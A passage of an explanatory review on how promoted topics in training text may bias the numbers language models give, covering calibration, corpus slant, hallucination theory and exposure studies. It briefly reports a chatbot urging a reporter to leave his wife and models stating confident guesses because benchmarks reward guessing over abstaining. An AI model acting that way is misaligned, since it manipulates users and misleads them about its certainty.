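# How heavily promoted topics in training text affect the numbers language models give

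## What counts as hype and what counts as a wrong number

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a very large amount of writing, much of it from the web. People ask chatbots like ChatGPT, which run on these models, for numbers such as a data scientist's salary, an investment's past return or the number of people a disease kills. Some of the topics they ask about, including cryptocurrency, artificial intelligence (AI) and fashionable diets, get more coverage on the web, and more favourable coverage, than their real-world importance would suggest. This coverage can make a model's numbers wrong only if three conditions hold. The text must misrepresent the topic, through either its amount or its content. Training on the text must change what the model learns, and that change must affect the number the model gives. Most studies examine only some of these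 conditions.

A language model first learns from a body of text called its training corpus. Software cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words and numbers, and the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, so a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts the model's internal settings a little at a time to lower that total. If some pages put a data scientist's salary at $110,000 and others at $150,000, the model learns to spread its probability over figures like these in a way that fits the pages but may not match the labour market. The pages are also incomplete, which *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (2026) identifies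 as one source of the uncertainty in a model's predictions.

Developers then post-train the model, using examples and ratings of answers to turn a text predictor into an assistant. After that, the model answers a question about salaries with a salary, whereas before it might have continued with a job advertisement. Many chatbots can now also search the web. Without search, the model produces figures from the parameters it learned in training. A numeric estimate is a quantity the model gives from memory in this way.

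### Volume, slant and promotion

Two measures describe how much a corpus contains about something. Exposure is how often the text mentions a particular thing, such as Bitcoin or the job title "nurse". Volume is the share of the corpus that is about a whole topic. Researchers measure volume by sorting pages with a classifier. *Organize the Web* (2025) defines 24 topics and, separately, 24 formats, which cover a page's style, intent and venue, and uses a large language model to label sample pages. In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), a similar classifier labelled 10.26% of the text in a filtered web corpus as entertainment, 10.22% as home and hobbies and 9.17% as education. Whether 10% is too much for entertainment depends on what it is compared with, such as hours of leisure, money spent or jobs, and that comparison has to come from outside the corpus.

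Slant is how much more favourable or unfavourable the text on a topic is than the facts warrant. A topic can have a large volume of text without a strong slant. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) reports that sport is the most common news subject in most of the South Slavic web collections it describes, and makes up a fifth of the news in the Macedonian one, but a thousand reports of the same match can all give the correct score. An obscure food supplement that only its sellers write about would have the opposite combination, with very little text and a strong slant. A hype topic has both outsized volume and a promotional slant.

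Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, took apart the promotion of chatbots to see what it consists of. The material was the websites of six chatbots, the public statements of 17 prominent technology figures and 86 *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. Bareis defines hype as a social dynamic that people create by staging and circulating, with emotion, an "opportunistically exaggerated and implausible" claim about something's value, and finds four recurring elements in the chatbot case:

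- Companies presented a text predictor as a store of knowledge. OpenAI's early page for ChatGPT invited users to "Ask me anything".
- Journalists and users dwelt on uncanny behaviour, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged a reporter to leave his wife.
- The press staged a battle between technology giants. This framing came more from the newspaper than from the executives, and Google's chief, Sundar Pichai, told the paper that the word "race" sometimes worried him.
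- Prominent figures spoke of AI as salvation or apocalypse.

Much of the hype is not praise. Bareis argues that frightening stories fed it too, because they also depicted chatbots as immensely powerful, so counting cheerful and gloomy words would be a poor way to measure slant. Few of the claims Bareis quotes contain a figure that can be checked. If such text changes a model's estimate of a salary or a return, it probably does so indirectly, by giving the general impression that a topic is important. Bareis's reading is interpretive and openly hostile to the people it describes, and it doesn't measure how accurate the coverage was or how much of any corpus it makes up. Slant can only be judged against the facts, and a bold forecast may come true, which is one reason to test models on quantities with an official record.

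### Error, confidence and intervals

The signed error of an estimate is the estimate minus the true value, usually as a percentage of the true value:

signed error = 100 × (estimate − true value) / true value

If a job pays $100,000, an estimate of $110,000 has a signed error of +10% and an estimate of $90,000 has one of −10%. These errors average to zero, so the mean signed error measures bias, meaning a tendency to err in one direction, rather than scatter. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models overestimated salaries by 11.03% on average in AI jobs and by 3.51% in closely matched other jobs. Because the models overestimated both, the figure relevant to hype is the gap of about 7.5 percentage points.

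Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about ninety of every hundred answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 35 right (70%), then gives 50 at 60% confidence and gets 25 right (50%). The gaps are 20 and 10 points, so the ECE is 15 points. The calculation ignores the sign of each gap, so an underconfident model and an overconfident one can have the same ECE.

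A model may report its own confidence as a number, or a second model may infer one from the hedging in its answer; *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) covers both methods. A self-reported number is still generated text. The position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model "has learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right". In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) had six leading models of the time estimate real-world quantities as probability distributions, using only what they had learned in training. The distributions were about as useful as five samples of the actual data, and the models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy.

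Intervals are a convenient way to test a model's confidence about quantities. The model gives a low and a high figure, with a stated 90% probability that the true value lies between them. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. If 63 out of 100 do, coverage is 63%, and the model is overconfident by 27 percentage points. A model could reach full coverage with absurdly wide intervals, so researchers often also use the Winkler score, where lower is better. At the 90% level, the score is the width of the interval plus 20 times the distance of any miss. If the true value is 110, the interval 95–105 scores 10 + 20 × 5 = 110, while the wider interval 85–115 contains the true value and scores 30.

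Bias and overconfidence are separate faults. The table shows three hypothetical models that estimate pay for many jobs that all actually pay $100,000.

| Typical estimates | 90% interval around each estimate | Biased? | Overconfident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered evenly from $80,000 to $120,000 | $2,000 either side | No | Yes |
| Close to $110,000 | $20,000 either side | Yes | No |
| Close to $110,000 | $2,000 either side | Yes | Yes |

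Real models are overconfident about numbers in general. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested several small models, without search, on order-of-magnitude puzzles such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. GPT-4o-mini's 90% intervals contained the answer 63% of the time, and its 99% intervals 64% of the time. Newer and larger models do better but are still overconfident. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave 11 models 1,000 forecasting questions and an archive of news articles to search. The 90% intervals of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, contained the answer 79.1% of the time, and those of the worst, DeepSeek v3.2, 61.5% of the time.

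Qin and Andriushchenko attribute the shortfall mainly to intervals that are too narrow, though they also note that some models' wide intervals still miss. An interval can also miss because it is in the wrong place, so low coverage alone is not enough to distinguish overconfidence from bias. Neither benchmark compares hype topics with others, so their results measure only the quality of the answers and serve as a baseline. A study can attribute errors to hype only if it shows that a model does worse on promoted topics than on comparable topics that are promoted less.

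### Deaths in the news and deaths in the records

Causes of death are a clear case of public text misstating proportions, because the text can be checked against official records. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) covers 15 causes that accounted for 76% of deaths in the United States in 2023. It compares each cause's share of those deaths with its share of articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths but received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism together received more than half. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people in the country that year, the ratio was more than 18,000. The three outlets differed little, despite their different politics.

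Acisu (2025) explains the counting in an accompanying methods document with the same title. The death counts came mostly from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the articles from Media Cloud, an open database of news. An article counted only if it used terms for the cause more than once, which removed most obituaries and passing mentions, and the search for "stroke" excluded golf. A rerun on more than 200 national news sources gave similar shares. The figure for terrorism is less reliable than the rest because articles about terrorism in armed conflicts counted as coverage, while the 16 deaths were only those in the United States.

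These figures show a skew in how much news coverage different causes of death receive. They do not measure training text or show that the coverage is slanted. All the homicide stories may be accurate, and Our World in Data does not argue that newspapers should cover causes of death in proportion to how many people they kill, since 2,000 daily deaths from heart disease are not news in the way that a murder is.

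### Whether skewed news skews human judgment

Psychologists have asked for decades whether people who read such news misjudge how common the dangers are. In the classic study, *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked Americans about 41 causes of death and found large errors. Stroke killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students in one experiment picked it as the more likely cause of death. In another experiment, one group estimated that homicide killed 8,441 people a year and suicide 6,675, when the true figures were 18,860 and 24,600.

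The group had the order of homicide and suicide backwards, and coverage in the local newspaper may be one reason. Over 184 days it had reported 278 deaths by homicide and 29 by suicide. Across all the causes, the number of deaths reported in the newspaper predicted people's errors better than any other single measure, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.56 in two groups. Lichtenstein and colleagues wrote only that "some portion" of the errors might be due to unrepresentative coverage. They also warned some participants about the influence of publicity and asked them to correct for it, but this did not help.

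People in this study guessed too high for rare causes and too low for common ones, so the researchers fitted a curve to that tendency and called a cause "overestimated" if the group's estimate was above the curve. The estimate for homicide was about twice what the curve predicted but still too low, with a signed error of −55%. Reports that a language model "overestimates" a hype topic are ambiguous in the same way. They could mean that the model's number is too high, or only that it is high compared with its numbers for similar topics.

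The conclusion that the media distort people's sense of risk entered textbooks largely because of the 1978 data. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, searched 816 articles for replications and found two, one German and one Swiss, that had measured both judgments and media coverage. The German study counted newspaper mentions, while the Swiss one asked participants how many deaths from each cause they could recall from news and entertainment media, including films and novels. Pachur ranked the causes of death by true frequency, by coverage and by people's estimates, and tested whether dramatic causes such as homicide and tornadoes ranked too high. They ranked too high in the coverage in all three datasets, though the German evidence was weak under one of two measures of drama, but in people's estimates only in the 1978 data. For the estimates, the three datasets combined favoured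 "no difference" between dramatic and undramatic causes by about 7 to 1.

People's estimates did track how many deaths from each cause they could recall among their own acquaintances. Pachur suggests that people discount what they know only from the media when they judge how common a danger is. But adding eight more datasets that lacked media measures made the overall evidence inconclusive. The analysis also used ranks, so it would miss an estimate that was far too high but left the order unchanged, which is the kind of error that matters most for a salary or an investment return.

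Skewed media coverage does not guarantee skewed estimates. In all three studies, the media coverage overrepresented dramatic deaths, but in two of them people's rankings showed no matching distortion. It is uncertain how far this carries over to language models. A model has no acquaintances whose deaths it could count, but its training text can include official mortality tables as well as crime reports. Only tests on models can show which of the two influences its answers more.

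## How skewed text could become a wrong number

Training rewards a model for predicting what people have written, whether or not it is true. A model that learned a skewed corpus perfectly would therefore reproduce the skew. Real models learn imperfectly, so their numbers can be more or less accurate than those in the corpus.

### What training rewards

Let c be a context, such as a question about an asset's yearly return, and let x be a possible continuation, such as "60%". The corpus distribution p(x|c) is the share of cases in which x follows c in the corpus, and q(x|c) is the probability the model gives to x. In this notation, the average training penalty is

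L(q) = −Σ p(x|c) log q(x|c)

where the sum runs over all possible continuations. This quantity is called the cross-entropy. A standard identity, which appears in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026), splits it into two parts:

L(q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The entropy H(p) measures how varied the text is, and the model cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q) measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the corpus. It is never negative and equals zero only when q equals p, so the penalty is lowest when the model gives every continuation exactly the probability it has in the corpus, whether or not the continuation is true.

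In an invented example, 1,000 documents in a corpus state an asset's yearly return. Of these, 800 are promotional and give 60%, while 200 are sober and give 5%, the true figure. The table shows the average penalty for five possible models.

| Probability given to 60% | Probability given to 5% | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
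| 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.69 |

The model that copies the corpus predicts it best, and the one that is almost sure of the truth predicts it worst. The copying model gives 60% with probability 0.8 and the true figure, 5%, with probability 0.2. Its mean answer is therefore 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 5% = 49%, a signed error of +880%. Its most likely answer is 60%, a signed error of +1,100%. Only a different mix of documents would change these figures.

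What a user sees depends on how the software picks an answer. If it draws at random from the model's distribution, four users in five see 60% and the fifth sees 5%. If it always takes the likeliest answer, everyone sees 60%. Post-trained models tend towards giving everyone the same answer. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which the chatbot Llama-2-13B-chat, asked for a random number between 1 and 10, put more than 60% of its probability on "5". If 80% of the corpus supports one figure, a chatbot like this could give that figure almost every time.

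The copying model is well calibrated to its training text, even where that text is false. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why training tends to produce calibration. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Lowering its probability for those answers would reduce its training penalty, so training should already have corrected this. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions, and the models without post-training were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. But the theory assumes that the test questions and their correct answers resemble a portion of the training text. Where most of the text is false, that assumption fails, and the same mechanism produces 80% confidence in a return of 60%.

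### Whether models filter out falsehood

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model would need a prohibitive amount of text to copy the corpus distribution perfectly. Real models have to generalize from patterns instead, which might favour the truth if true statements fit together better than false ones.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only copied frequencies would give each solution half of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability. When a single false rule generated all the errors for a type of problem, the correct solution got 48.8%, slightly less than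 half because the false solutions were slightly shorter. The same contrast appeared in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters.

Models also favored the false rule more often when it made up more of the corpus. When its solutions were 60% of the corpus, models ranked the false solution above the true one in 72% of test pairs, and at 80% they did so in 90% of pairs. Random errors had less effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, models still gave the correct one 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% they would have given it by copying the corpus proportions.

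If this carries over to ordinary text, promoters who all repeat the same figure would mislead a model more than promoters who each invent their own. It may not carry over fully, because a correct solution follows from rules that a model can learn from other problems, while an asset's return is an isolated fact that a model has less to check against. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, and also found that models favored the truth over one false rule of a different construction.

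### "How large" and "how common"

Suppose the invented asset now gets half as much coverage, with 400 promotional documents and 100 sober ones. The mix is the same, so the mean is still 49% and the most likely answer is still 60%. For questions about how large something is, the error therefore depends on the slant of the coverage and not on its volume.

The volume of slanted text does matter when a question covers several topics, because it determines how much weight that text has in the average. If someone asks what investments in general return, the relevant text might include the 1,000 documents on the hyped asset and 1,000 on ordinary assets that correctly give 5%. The mean over all of them is 27%. With only 500 documents on the hyped asset, the mean would be about 20%.

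When the question is how common something is, the amount of text about it can mislead a model even if every document is accurate. In another invented case, 50 of 1,000 new firms are AI firms. Each AI firm gets ten articles and each other firm gets one, so 500 of the 1,450 articles, or 34%, are about AI firms, although only 5% of the firms are. A model that continues the phrase "The new company develops" should mention AI about a third of the time. If each AI firm got only five articles, the share of articles about AI firms would fall to 21%. Newspapers show the same skew when they report far more homicides than heart attacks.

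But the derivation only covers what the model tends to write about, not the percentages it states. If the corpus contains many official statistics on the share of AI firms, a model can learn the figure from them. Then, as with a question about size, only the slant of those statements matters. If such statements are rare and the model relies instead on how often AI firms are mentioned, the amount of text about them could distort the answer.

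Hu, Zhang and colleagues describe experiments in which these two kinds of output differed. Models that were told a coin lands heads 70% of the time could repeat the figure correctly, but their own probabilities for "heads" and "tails" did not match it. A model could likewise bring up AI firms far too often and still state their share correctly. The mathematics therefore does not guarantee that the volume of text affects stated percentages, which remains a hypothesis to test.

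### How a model could separate promotion from records

The corpus distribution is a blend of what different kinds of source write. If s stands for the kind of source, then

p(x|c) = Σ p(s|c) p(x|s,c)

where p(s|c) is the probability that a text with context c comes from source s. A model that infers the source from the context can therefore escape the skew without breaking the rule that training rewards. In the invented example, promotional documents outnumber sober ones by 4 to 1. Suppose a question has the dry wording of a financial regulator, and such wording is 16 times as common in the sober documents. The odds become 4 to 16, so the model should give 80% of its probability to the sober figure. The likeliest answer is now 5% and the mean is 16%.

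In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that truthful sources share features such as a formal style, and that a model learns to represent them as a group, or "persona". They fine-tuned Alpaca, an early assistant model, on true answers to some questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods. Its rate of truthful answers to other questions rose from 39% to 74% according to an automated judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. The training questions contained no facts that would help with the test questions, so the model had probably shifted towards a more truthful kind of source.

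In a second experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained tiny models on equations from invented sources, some of which used the wrong meaning for certain operators. The models could infer that a truthful source would also be right about new operators only if the truthful sources formed a recognizable group. They failed when each source was right about different operators. Real outlets may resemble these mixed sources. A newspaper can be careful about election results and credulous about AI start-ups, so its general reliability would be a poor guide to its figures on a heavily promoted topic.

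Models may also learn more from sources that have proved reliable. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) used one random string to mark definitions that agreed with the other training data and another to mark definitions that didn't. In later training, a 2.8-billion-parameter model learned new definitions more readily if they had the reliable string. The differences were small, though they grew with model size. Puzzlingly, on a direct test of what the definitions meant, the model did better on those marked with a string it had never seen than on those with the reliable string.

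Models usually train on documents without source labels, so they have to rely mainly on superficial style to tell sources apart, as *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out, and a promoter can imitate the style of a financial report. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers supplied such a label by putting each document's web address at its top. This helped models distinguish kinds of page, such as a meme and a financial report about the same executive, and an address in the prompt could then steer the answers.

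*Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models trained on false documents that began with a warning that they were false. The warnings weakened the models' belief in outlandish claims but had little or no effect on plausible ones, even though the models could identify the documents as false when asked. An exaggerated but believable return is closer to the plausible kind. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models given conflicting texts in a prompt favoured the more credible source, but repeating a claim could reverse that preference. That experiment tested how models use text in a prompt, not how they learn, so it supports a similar effect in training only by analogy.

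### Frequent associations as shortcuts

Even a model that has learned the right figure may fail to use it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal account of such failures. Its standard example is a person who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, because text usually associates short distances with walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash.

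In their notation, z is the prompt. A key k is a cue in the prompt, such as "50 metres" or "car wash", and a task t is the relation or rule the model applies to that cue. The prior π(k,t) is how often the key occurs in the training corpus, as a share of all keys, multiplied by how often that task accompanies it. The correct path is the pair (k\*, t\*), which leads to the answer y\*, and the shortcut is the pair (k_s, t_s), which leads to the answer y_s. The main result is

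P(y_s|z) / P(y\*|z) ≳ [π(k_s,t_s) / π(k\*,t\*)] × [P(y_s|z; k_s,t_s) / P(y\*|z; k\*,t\*)]

where ≳ means "at least approximately". The first ratio on the right compares how common the two paths are in the corpus, and the second compares how firmly each path leads to its own answer. If the shortcut is more common and at least as firm, the model favours the wrong answer.

The result depends on three strong assumptions: only the two paths have any real weight, each leads almost exclusively to its own answer, and the rest of the prompt doesn't change the balance between them. The last assumption matters most because it means that corpus frequency alone determines that balance.

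In a more general version, the prompt can multiply or divide the weight of each path by up to a factor of B. The shortcut is then sure to dominate only if it is more than B² times as common as the correct path. If B is 4, the threshold is 16, so a shortcut that is 10 times as common may not dominate, but one that is 20 times as common will.

For a hype topic, the common path might be to give an asset's best-known return when the question is about what a typical holder earned after fees. Hu, Tong and colleagues did not test numeric questions like this. They tested choices between two answers, with web search turned off:

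- In 2,925 questions, a description fitted two similar scientists until a final fact ruled one out. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2, depending also on how much the model reasoned first. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, no model got more than 3.4% wrong.
- In 500 everyday dilemmas like the car wash, error rates ranged from 3.6% to 36.4%.

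The models often had the facts they needed. In 61% of the cases where Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little reasoning, chose the wrong scientist, it answered separate questions about both scientists correctly. This is evidence of a gap between what a model has learned and what it answers. The researchers had no access to the training corpora and did not measure any frequencies, so the result is not evidence that corpus frequency causes the gap.

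The researchers also checked whether models simply prefer famous people, measuring fame by the traffic, length and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, but all the models made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. GPT-5.2, with more reasoning, got 8.2% of those questions wrong, compared with 13.5% of the rest. The researchers concluded that any shortcut comes from specific associations, such as between a person and a prize, and that general fame does not explain the errors.

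### Why wrong answers sound confident

Kalai and colleagues address a different part of the problem, why models give confident false answers when they could say "I don't know". They treat the two stages of training separately.

For the first stage, they compare writing a correct answer with the easier job of judging whether a given answer is valid. Any model can do the judging, because one can count an answer as valid whenever the model's probability for it is above a threshold. A model that judges badly must then also write errors:

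error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgment rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid answers, |E| is the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ measures miscalibration at the threshold. A birthday has one valid date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. Ordinary training also keeps δ small. If nothing in the text reveals a person's birthday, the model cannot tell the right date from the wrong ones, so it has to make errors.

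The result builds on *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which linked the error rate to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model without post-training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This assumes the facts follow no pattern, the model is calibrated and the training text contains no errors. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) adds that the miscalibration term depends on the true distribution of facts, which is often unknown.

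Heavily promoted topics don't fit these conditions well, because facts about them appear many times and the text about them is often wrong. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that models can repeat errors from their training text, which they call "garbage in, garbage out". They expect higher error rates with such text but don't analyze this formally.

The post-training part of the argument applies to any topic. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. Developers who optimize for these scores teach their models to state a single best guess.

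For the invented asset, the best guess under this grading is 60%, with no mention of the 20% of documents that disagree. The grading also ignores the size of an error, so an answer of 6% would count as just as wrong as 60%. If graders instead penalized the squared distance from the truth, the best answer, according to the probabilities a model copied from the corpus, would be 49%.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. If a model had 80% confidence in the 60% return, its expected score for answering would be 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it should abstain. But if 950 of the 1,000 documents were promotional and its confidence rose to 95%, its expected score would be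 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = +0.5 points, and it would give the false figure. Although better grading can discourage guesses, it cannot detect when a model's confidence comes from slanted text.

### Four hypotheses

These mechanisms suggest four hypotheses about the numbers models give on hype topics.

More mentions of a topic could make a model's numbers about it more accurate. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model's first stage of training to cause errors on facts that appear more than once, and Hu, Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that models make more errors about rare diseases than common ones. If so, heavily promoted topics should be among the safest to ask about, provided the repeated figures are right.

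Another possible explanation is a form of popularity bias in which a model gives larger numbers for well-known things, regardless of what the text reports about them. The results on scientists are evidence against a simple preference for famous names, but they come from choosing between two people, which is a different task from estimating a salary.

The third hypothesis is that slant in the training text shifts the model's estimates, as in the example of the 800 promotional documents. If so, the errors should follow the direction of the slant, and a topic with mostly hostile coverage should get numbers that are too low.

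The last possibility is that the effect comes from something other than the topic's coverage in the training text. Post-training might cause it, since Nakkiran and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards good answers, systematically breaks calibration. A model that has learned to describe itself as an AI may also favour AI. Or the wording of the question might lead the model to give a high figure, for instance by calling a field "promising".

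The observed links between exposure and model judgments are consistent with more than one of these hypotheses, so telling them apart requires tests whose results would differ depending on which is correct. One such test is a name swap, in which a researcher changes only the label in a prompt, such as the name of an industry.

| Hypothesis | Add accurate, neutral text on the topic | Make the text more promotional at the same volume | Swap in the hyped name |
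|---|---|---|---|
| More mentions, more accuracy | Errors shrink | Accuracy improves only if the added claims are true | Smaller errors, in no fixed direction |
| Fame inflates size | Estimates rise | Little change | Higher estimates for any famous name, praised or not |
| Slant shifts estimates | Estimates move towards the truth | Estimates move towards the promoted figure | Higher estimates for praised names, lower for disparaged ones |
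| Post-training, AI identity or wording | Little change | Little change | The gap depends on the post-training or the wording |

The table's predictions apply to questions about size. For questions about how common something is, neutral text could also raise the estimate, which would look like the effect of fame. An effect of AI identity should appear for AI but not for cryptocurrency or diets. An effect of post-training should be weak or absent in the same model before post-training. Several hypotheses could hold at once. For example, heavy coverage might make a model accurate about Bitcoin's price on a given day, which thousands of pages record, while slant raises its estimate of what a typical buyer earned.

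## Studies that compare exposure with model judgments

More mentions of a topic in the training text could make a model's numbers about it more accurate, or could only make them larger. To test either idea, researchers need to know how often the text mentions the topic. Outsiders cannot find this out for most commercial models because companies keep their training text private. The main exception is OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the full training text. Researchers who study other models use stand-ins for exposure, such as Wikipedia page views or counts of academic publications.

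### Popularity scores and mention counts

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, built a searchable index of the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two OLMo models, which have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. They randomly drew 5,000 entities of each of five types (people, places, organizations, works of art and products) from Wikidata, a free database of facts. An entity's exposure score is the number of times its name or one of its aliases appears in the corpus. They used another model, GPT-4.1, to remove ambiguous aliases that would inflate the count, such as "us", which can mean the United States or be a pronoun. For each type they kept the 200 entities with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most, for a total of 2,000.

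They then asked the OLMo models how popular these entities are, using two methods. In the direct method, a model gave each entity a whole number from 0 to 1,000, and the researchers averaged three answers. In the pairwise method, a model saw two entities, chose the more popular one and briefly justified the choice, and the majority of three answers counted. This took about 4.8 million prompts. To turn the choices into a ranking, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entity i a strength s_i such that

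P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

An entity with a strength of 3 should therefore beat one with a strength of 1 in three comparisons out of four.

The table shows the Spearman rank correlation between each ranking and exposure, averaged over the five types. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Wikipedia page views from July 2015 to December 2024 serve as an outside measure of popularity.

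| Entities | Wikipedia views | 7B model, 0–1000 score | 7B model, pairwise | 32B model, 0–1000 score | 32B model, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.755 | 0.614 | 0.737 | 0.753 | 0.795 |
| Rarest 200 of each type | 0.101 | 0.235 | 0.283 | 0.243 | 0.308 |
| Most mentioned 200 of each type | 0.408 | 0.302 | 0.450 | 0.358 | 0.509 |

The larger model's judgments were closer to exposure on average with both methods, and its pairwise ranking matched exposure better than page views did. The direct scores were less dependable. For the most mentioned people, the 32B model's pairwise ranking had a correlation of 0.602 with exposure, but its 0–1000 scores had a correlation of only 0.126, well below the smaller model's 0.480. Apparently, a model can rank famous people fairly well but still score their fame poorly.

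The correlations for all entities overstate how closely the model judgments match exposure, because the sample contains only the most and least mentioned entities. A ranking that put the 200 most mentioned entities above the 200 least mentioned, but ordered each group at random, would have a correlation of about 0.75. Most of the overall correlation therefore reflects an ability to tell famous entities from obscure ones, and the match within each group is much weaker.

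Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow exposure more closely than they follow Wikipedia popularity. But all the correlations they report are with exposure. The 32B model's pairwise judgments match exposure better than page views do, which doesn't show how well the judgments match page views.

Popularity is also an unusual quantity to test, because it partly depends on how often something is mentioned. A model that calls a frequently mentioned singer popular is probably right, and there is no official record to show how far its judgment is too high or too low. The study is evidence that the amount of text about a thing is related to what a model learns about it, but it does not show that exposure distorts a model's estimates of salaries, returns or any other quantity.

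### Fame as a shortcut in comparisons

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, studied quantities that do have a true value. They took ten attributes from Wikidata, including river length, city population, stadium capacity and the heat of chili peppers. They asked ten models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. Each pair appeared in 12 prompts, which combined six wordings with both orders of the items, and half of the wordings asked for the smaller item. The researchers also asked each model for the quantities themselves and found that its choices often disagreed with its own numbers. The models would have been right substantially more often if they had compared those numbers.

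Fame could explain some of these errors, but its effect is hard to isolate because famous things are often larger. The item with more page views was the larger one in 68% of country pairs and 65% of stadium pairs, but in only 24% of chemical element pairs, since light elements such as hydrogen and carbon are the famous ones. A model that knew every population exactly would therefore seem to favour famous countries.

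To get around this, Lehmann and colleagues coded every question for four yes-or-no features:

- whether the correct ranking put the more popular item on top
- whether the larger item came first in the prompt
- whether the larger item's name was the one more associated in text with words like "longest" or "biggest", which they call co-occurrence
- whether the model's own numbers gave the right order

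Four such features make 16 combinations. The researchers found the combination with the fewest questions and sampled that many questions from each of the others. In the balanced set, each feature is present in exactly half of the questions and is unrelated to the other three.

The study measured the effect of a feature with a risk ratio, which is a model's accuracy when the feature is present divided by its accuracy when the feature is absent. If a model comparing the lengths of two rivers is right 66% of the time when the more famous river is longer and 55% of the time when it is shorter, the ratio is 1.2.

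For fame, the ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 in models of every size. For co-occurrence, they were smaller, at about 1.05 to 1.15. The strongest shortcut was the order of the two names. Qwen3-1.7B, one of the smallest models, was almost twice as likely to be right when the correct answer was in the position it chose more often. In the largest models, having the right numbers raised accuracy by a factor of about 1.5. The ratios depend on how accurate a model is when a feature is absent, so they are better for comparing features within one model than for comparing models.

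This is fairly direct evidence of a popularity bias in judgments about size, though a small one. Balancing removes the influence of only the four features. The researchers calculate that a hidden factor could explain the effects of fame and co-occurrence if it was linked to both the feature and the model's accuracy by a risk ratio of about 1.1 to 1.6, which is not very strong. The study also measured fame by page views rather than mentions in a corpus. Most importantly for hype, it tested choices between two things, and a model that wrongly picks the more famous river may still give that river's length correctly.

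Hu, Tong and colleagues asked about pairs of scientists and found no general bias towards the more famous person. The two results can both be true, since these researchers asked who fitted a description, not who or what was larger.

### When models use the numbers they have

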